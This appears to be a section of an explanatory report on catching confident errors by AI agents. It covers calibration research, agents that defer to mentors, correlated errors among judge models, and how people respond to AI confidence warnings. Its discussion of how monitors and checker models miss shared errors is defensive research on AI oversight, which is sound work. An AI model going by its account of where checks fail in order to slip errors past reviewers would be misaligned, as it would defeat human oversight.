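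Size alone doesn't seem to make a model's confidence more informative. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models know their own abilities, found that calibration doesn't rise steadily with the number of parameters. In Wu and colleagues' comparison on SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than GPT-5 (55% against 44%), but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.84 for GPT-5. This shows that a knowledgeable model can be poor at recognising its errors, though companies don't publish enough about their training to explain the gap between these two models.

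More varied training may matter more than size. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trained a separate model on seven datasets to predict whether an agent would succeed. This model gave the best-calibrated predictions of the methods tested on GAIA, a benchmark of practical assistant tasks that was not among the seven. The paper also found that transfer was difficult between tasks that require very different kinds of thinking. Developers may not need to retrain a separate predictor whenever the agent changes. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* moved such a predictor between versions of a model from different stages of training, and the predictor's AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.89.

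Developers could use confession training even more widely, because its grader doesn't need the right answers. Barak and colleagues want to add it to all of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning, so that training for honesty grows with training for ability. Calibration rewards need graded outcomes, which limits where developers can use them. Developers could grade many more kinds of work than they do now, and each one would leave fewer unfamiliar tasks. Calibration rewards would help with the double charges only if someone had first included a slow payment server in the grading.

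## What can catch the errors that the agent does not flag?

Catching a confident error takes a check that doesn't depend on the agent's own confidence, because an agent that decides for itself when to ask won't ask about these errors. Suppose a wrong action costs $1,000 and a person can check it beforehand for $5. If the agent has a probability p of being right, it should ask when

(1 − p) × $1,000 > $5

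which means whenever p is below 99.5%. In general, asking pays when the chance of error times the loss is greater than the cost of asking.

Now suppose the agent works in a field where it reports 99.9% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. It estimates that a check saves 0.001 × $1,000 = $1 on average, so it never spends the $5. Its errors cost an average of 0.4 × $1,000 = $400 per action. The agent is honest and applies the rule correctly, but anyone who knew its real success rate would check every action and save $395 on average.

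The rule assumes that the person always catches the error. If the person notices only a share d of errors, asking pays when

(1 − p) × d × loss > cost of asking

With d = 50%, the agent should ask only below 99%.

Showing that an agent can safely skip checks at such thresholds takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% sure that it is right at least 99.5% of the time, someone would have to grade about 600 actions and find no errors. Showing that the agent in the example is unreliable is much easier. Checking its first ten actions in any new field costs $50, and the chance that all ten are right is only 0.6%. But someone has to recognise that the field is new, which is also a problem for the theory of agents that ask for help.

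### Agents that know when to ask

Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced "knows what it knows" learning in 2008. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses. For each question, it must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know", after which it sees the right answer. With high probability, it must never give an inaccurate answer, and the number of times it says "I don't know" must stay below a fixed limit. It must meet both requirements even if an adversary chooses the questions.

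If the answers it learns contain no noise, a simple method works. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the answers so far and answers only when they all agree. Suppose the shop's coding agent considers three hypotheses about how long the payment server takes to reply:

- at most thirty seconds for every payment
- up to sixty seconds for foreign cards and thirty for others
- up to sixty seconds for payments above $500 and thirty for others.

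For a $20 payment with a domestic card, all three hypotheses give thirty seconds, so the agent answers. For a $20 payment with a foreign card, they give different answers, so the agent asks. Each reply rules out at least one hypothesis, so the agent never needs to ask more than twice.

This guarantee requires one of the hypotheses to be true. The agent treats a question as familiar when its hypotheses agree, so it misses any mistake they all share. For example, if the delay really depends on the time of day, all three hypotheses still give thirty seconds for the domestic payment, and the agent answers wrongly without asking.

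Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that keeps a set of its most probable world models and chooses the plan that does best under the least favourable one. A larger set makes the agent more pessimistic. The agent can also defer to a mentor, such as a person. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of deferring falls to zero.

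The argument works even if the agent knows nothing about the event. Suppose nobody has ever deleted the shop's customer records. The data then fit equally well with a model in which deletion is harmless and a model in which it ends all future reward. If the second model is in the set, the agent plans for it and leaves the records alone.

For this to work, the agent's models must include the truth and a version of it in which the new event is disastrous. If the models represent whether a payment succeeded but not how many times the shop charged the customer, they can't describe a double charge, so the agent has no reason to avoid one. The guarantee also covers only unprecedented events, so it doesn't cover double charges, which the shop had already made.

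Plaut and colleagues' *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) deals with irreparable harm of any kind. Most learning algorithms try many behaviours to see what works, which is unacceptable if a single mistake can be fatal. Small risks add up, so an agent must be about 99.99% safe at each step to have a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor at a steady rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. It can ask less and less often if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and if lessons carry over between similar situations. More exactly, copying what the mentor did in situation s′ when the agent is in situation s may add a risk of at most

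L × distance(s, s′)

for some constant L. The agent can then ask whenever it is too far from any situation in which it knows what the mentor would do.

This distance has to reflect what matters for safety. A change that doesn't appear in the agent's input, such as new rules at the payment provider, leaves the distance at zero, so the agent doesn't ask.

An engineer may be able to justify such assumptions for a narrow control system with a known list of inputs, but nobody can yet justify them for a language model, whose hypotheses and measure of similarity are implicit in billions of parameters. The Scientist AI's guardrail has a related weakness because it withholds an answer only if the system's own model predicts harm.

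### Measuring the outcome

After releasing the payment fix, the shop could test it by comparing card charges with orders. If the fix still charges 1% of customers twice, the shop has a 95% chance of seeing at least one double charge in the first 300 orders. It can then refund the customer and withdraw the fix. Records deleted by a faulty database migration may be unrecoverable, so the shop needs to test the migration on a copy first.

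As agents improve, passing a test may become weaker evidence that their work is correct. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), stronger models produce wrong outputs that pass fixed checks more often. The table, which assumes that every working fix passes the tests, shows how this could make a better agent's approved work less reliable.

| Agent | Fixes that work | Failing fixes that pass the tests | Passing fixes that work |
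|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 60% | 10% | 94% |
| Stronger | 80% | 50% | 89% |

The stronger agent makes half as many errors, but the tests miss far more of them. The paper recommends remeasuring a check's error rate whenever the model changes. This requires outcomes from outside the check, such as the shop's records of real payments.

### Predictors trained on past results

A developer can also train a separate model to predict the agent's success from its record. The theorem on loss prediction implies that this helps only if the agent's confidence leaves out information that the predictor can use.

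Holistic Trajectory Calibration, the method in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, looks for such information across the whole task. It summarises the probabilities of all the tokens the agent writes in 48 numbers, which describe how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, what it was at the start and end, and how long the work was. A logistic regression uses these numbers to estimate the chance of success. The researchers chose a simple model because graded agent runs are expensive, and it beat neural networks with 100 to 400 examples.

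The table compares predictors trained on the dataset used for testing with predictors trained elsewhere.

| Trained elsewhere on | Tested on | ECE, same dataset | ECE, trained elsewhere | AUROC, same dataset | AUROC, trained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.082 | 0.070 | 0.729 | 0.732 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.102 | 0.304 | 0.706 | 0.629 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.048 | 0.081 | 0.816 | 0.792 |
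| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.031 | 0.504 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| Seven datasets | GAIA | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.686 | 0.647 |

Moving the predictor from one set of factual questions to another did not reduce its performance. On Humanity's Last Exam, the transferred predictor ranked the answers as well as one trained on the exam itself, but its probabilities were about 50 percentage points off. The Brier scores suggest that the agents got only about a tenth of these questions right, so a predictor trained on easier questions greatly overestimated their success rate. Recalibration could correct that, but it could not restore the predictor's lost ability to tell right answers from wrong ones on GPQA.

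Even on familiar tasks, the method's AUROCs show that it misses many errors. It also relies on the agent's token probabilities. If the agent holds a false belief firmly and doesn't hesitate at any step, these probabilities may show no sign of the error.

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* uses the agent's written reasoning instead. Qwen3-8B answered questions, then judged its answers to give each one a starting confidence. A second model read the reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether Qwen3-8B had seriously considered two different answers or corrected an earlier claim. The researchers then recalibrated the confidence within groups defined by these properties and by topic.

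Their results on computer security show why grouping answers by topic alone isn't enough. Among answers with 70% to 80% confidence, the average confidence was 76% and the accuracy 75%. But when the reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, only 50% were right, compared with 91% of the rest. Grouping answers by reasoning as well as topic lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15% on four benchmarks, compared with grouping by topic alone. A cruder version that used only the length of the reasoning and counts of phrases such as "perhaps" helped less.

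The researchers also applied each predictor to the other three benchmarks without refitting it. In 11 of these 12 transfers it beat the raw confidence. The published figures imply that in seven it also beat a more demanding baseline, a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy on the new benchmark. All five failures involved PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure facts, on which Qwen3-8B was right 21% of the time, compared with 62% to 83% on the other benchmarks. The predictors therefore worked much better on new questions than they did after a large change in how often the model was right, which is what an agent faces when it moves into a field it knows badly.

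### Second opinions from other models

Another model may catch an error that the agent does not flag, but it often shares the agent's false belief. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models from one leaderboard on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those built by different companies.

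These shared errors distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked right answers as wrong on questions it would have got wrong itself.

A majority vote among models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

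Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information such a panel contains. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli had nine leading models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth 2.2 votes. A hundred such judges would be worth 2.5. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

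Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Those people often disagreed, so some of the panel's shared errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But the panel was also worth only about two independent votes on a different task, which was to compare pairs of responses.

Adding judges can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted. If the answer is so plausible that each judge has a 60% chance of accepting it, a majority of nine independent judges has a 73% chance of accepting it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns of the same effect when judges share blind spots. Asking one model repeatedly gives even less protection. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found a median correlation of 1.00 between the underlying errors of repeated samples from the same model.

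#### Choosing a better checker

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show what determines how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will accept 3.7%. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 reduces this to 2.8%. Keeping the correlation at 0.3 but replacing the second model with one that accepts only 5% of false claims reduces it to 2.5%.

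Their experiments with 15 open models had similar results. For one type of probe on the models' activations, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. A developer should therefore care more about the second model's accuracy than about which company made it.

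Gorbett and colleagues also exposed some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave each model pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and that it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. It can't expose the rest because the models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, as they would with a firm misconception. A detector trained on the models' activations found shared errors with an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones.

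#### When another opinion helps

A second model can still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), models reviewed code and documents that contained planted errors. One review by the same model in a fresh session plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, a larger share than two reviews by the same model found. The reviewers also differed in ability, so the gain may not come from diversity alone.

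Disagreement can also show when verification is worthwhile. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven judges with the result of a separate verification step. When the judges split four to three, this raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Most other votes were so one-sided that replacing a judge made no difference. The paper suggests skipping verification for those votes, which saves effort but leaves every unanimous error uncorrected.

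Results on multiple-choice tests may overstate what a group of models can catch. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often every model in a group fails on the same question, in which case no method of choosing between their answers can succeed. The models almost never all failed on multiple-choice questions, but they sometimes did on open-ended mathematics and code. They also began to fail together on science questions when the researchers removed the answer options. An agent's work is usually open-ended, so a group of agents may have no right answer to choose from. In Kaddour and colleagues' coding tests, three models' forecasts usually agreed and were usually wrong.

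### What people do with a warning

A warning prevents harm only if someone acts on it. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of warning on 272 people. Each participant judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000, based on details such as age, education and working hours. One group worked alone, and the others saw predictions from a model that was right on 80% of the cases. The table shows what else each group saw and how it scored.

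| Information | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the model's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. Participants who saw only the overall accuracy followed the AI more often, but this didn't significantly improve their scores. The model's accuracy on similar people came from a second model, a decision tree trained to predict where the first one made mistakes. It sorted people into small clusters and reported how often the first model had been right about each cluster.

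The researchers deliberately included eight wrong predictions. For four of them, the AI's confidence and its accuracy on similar people were both low, so either one was a useful warning. For the other four, both were misleadingly high. The next table shows how each kind of information changed the odds that people followed the AI, compared with seeing only the prediction.

| Case | With confidence | With accuracy on similar people |
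|---|---|---|
| AI right | × 2.1 | × 2.2 |
| AI wrong, low figures | × 0.61 | × 0.55 |
| AI wrong, high figures | × 2.8 | × 1.9 |

People used both kinds of information sensibly, which helped them when the figures were informative and hurt them when they weren't. The last row matters most for confident errors, and there both kinds of information made people more likely to follow a wrong prediction.

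Most of the same researchers later described this experiment for doctors in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), where they write that reliability on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was "wrong but confident". The original results don't support this. In those cases, showing accuracy on similar people did less harm than showing confidence, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and both did more harm than showing the prediction alone.

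The experiment also couldn't test the most promising use of a track record, which is to show people when it conflicts with the agent's stated confidence. The researchers chose cases in which the two figures were both above or both below 80%, so participants never saw a conflict like 99.9% confidence in a database migration from an agent that had succeeded at only six of its last ten. Such a conflict might well make people look more closely.

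Other experiments give mixed results. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong, but showing its past performance seemed to make them rely on it even when it was wrong. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews an earlier study in which showing confidence helped people match their trust to the AI's reliability but did not by itself improve the decisions that people and the AI made together.

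Explanations can make a confident error more persuasive. Digital Health Insights reports that when an AI's diagnosis was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only the answer and by 21.1% if they also saw an explanation written by a language model. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that wrong advice didn't mislead clinicians, who performed best when they saw only the AI's prediction. People who could have done the task themselves are probably best placed to catch a confident error.

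#### The cost of too many warnings

Warnings take time and can do harm. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that low displayed confidence made people trust the AI less, agree with it less and take longer over each case. Their performance also fell slightly.

People may also stop paying attention if most warnings are false. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and gets ten wrong. A sensitive alarm flags nine of the ten errors, but also 10% of the correct actions, so only nine of its 108 warnings are real. If each check costs $5 and each error costs $1,000, all 108 are still worth checking under the threshold rule. But reviewers who grow careless might notice only three of the nine flagged errors. A stricter alarm might flag seven errors and 2% of the correct actions, or about 27 actions in all, and reviewers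 who check each one properly would catch all seven errors.

One way to reduce the number of warnings is to show them only to people who need them. The system in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) predicts how likely a person is to rely on an AI with and without a cue about its reliability, and uses the two predictions to decide whether to show the cue. But its predictions can be wrong. After one participant had watched the AI fail several times in a row, the system still predicted about a 96% chance that the participant would rely on the AI.

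Even the sensitive alarm in the example misses one error in ten, and a confidently wrong agent would trigger far fewer warnings. A developer therefore also has to check a random sample of unflagged actions, with more checks in new kinds of work, to estimate how many errors get through.
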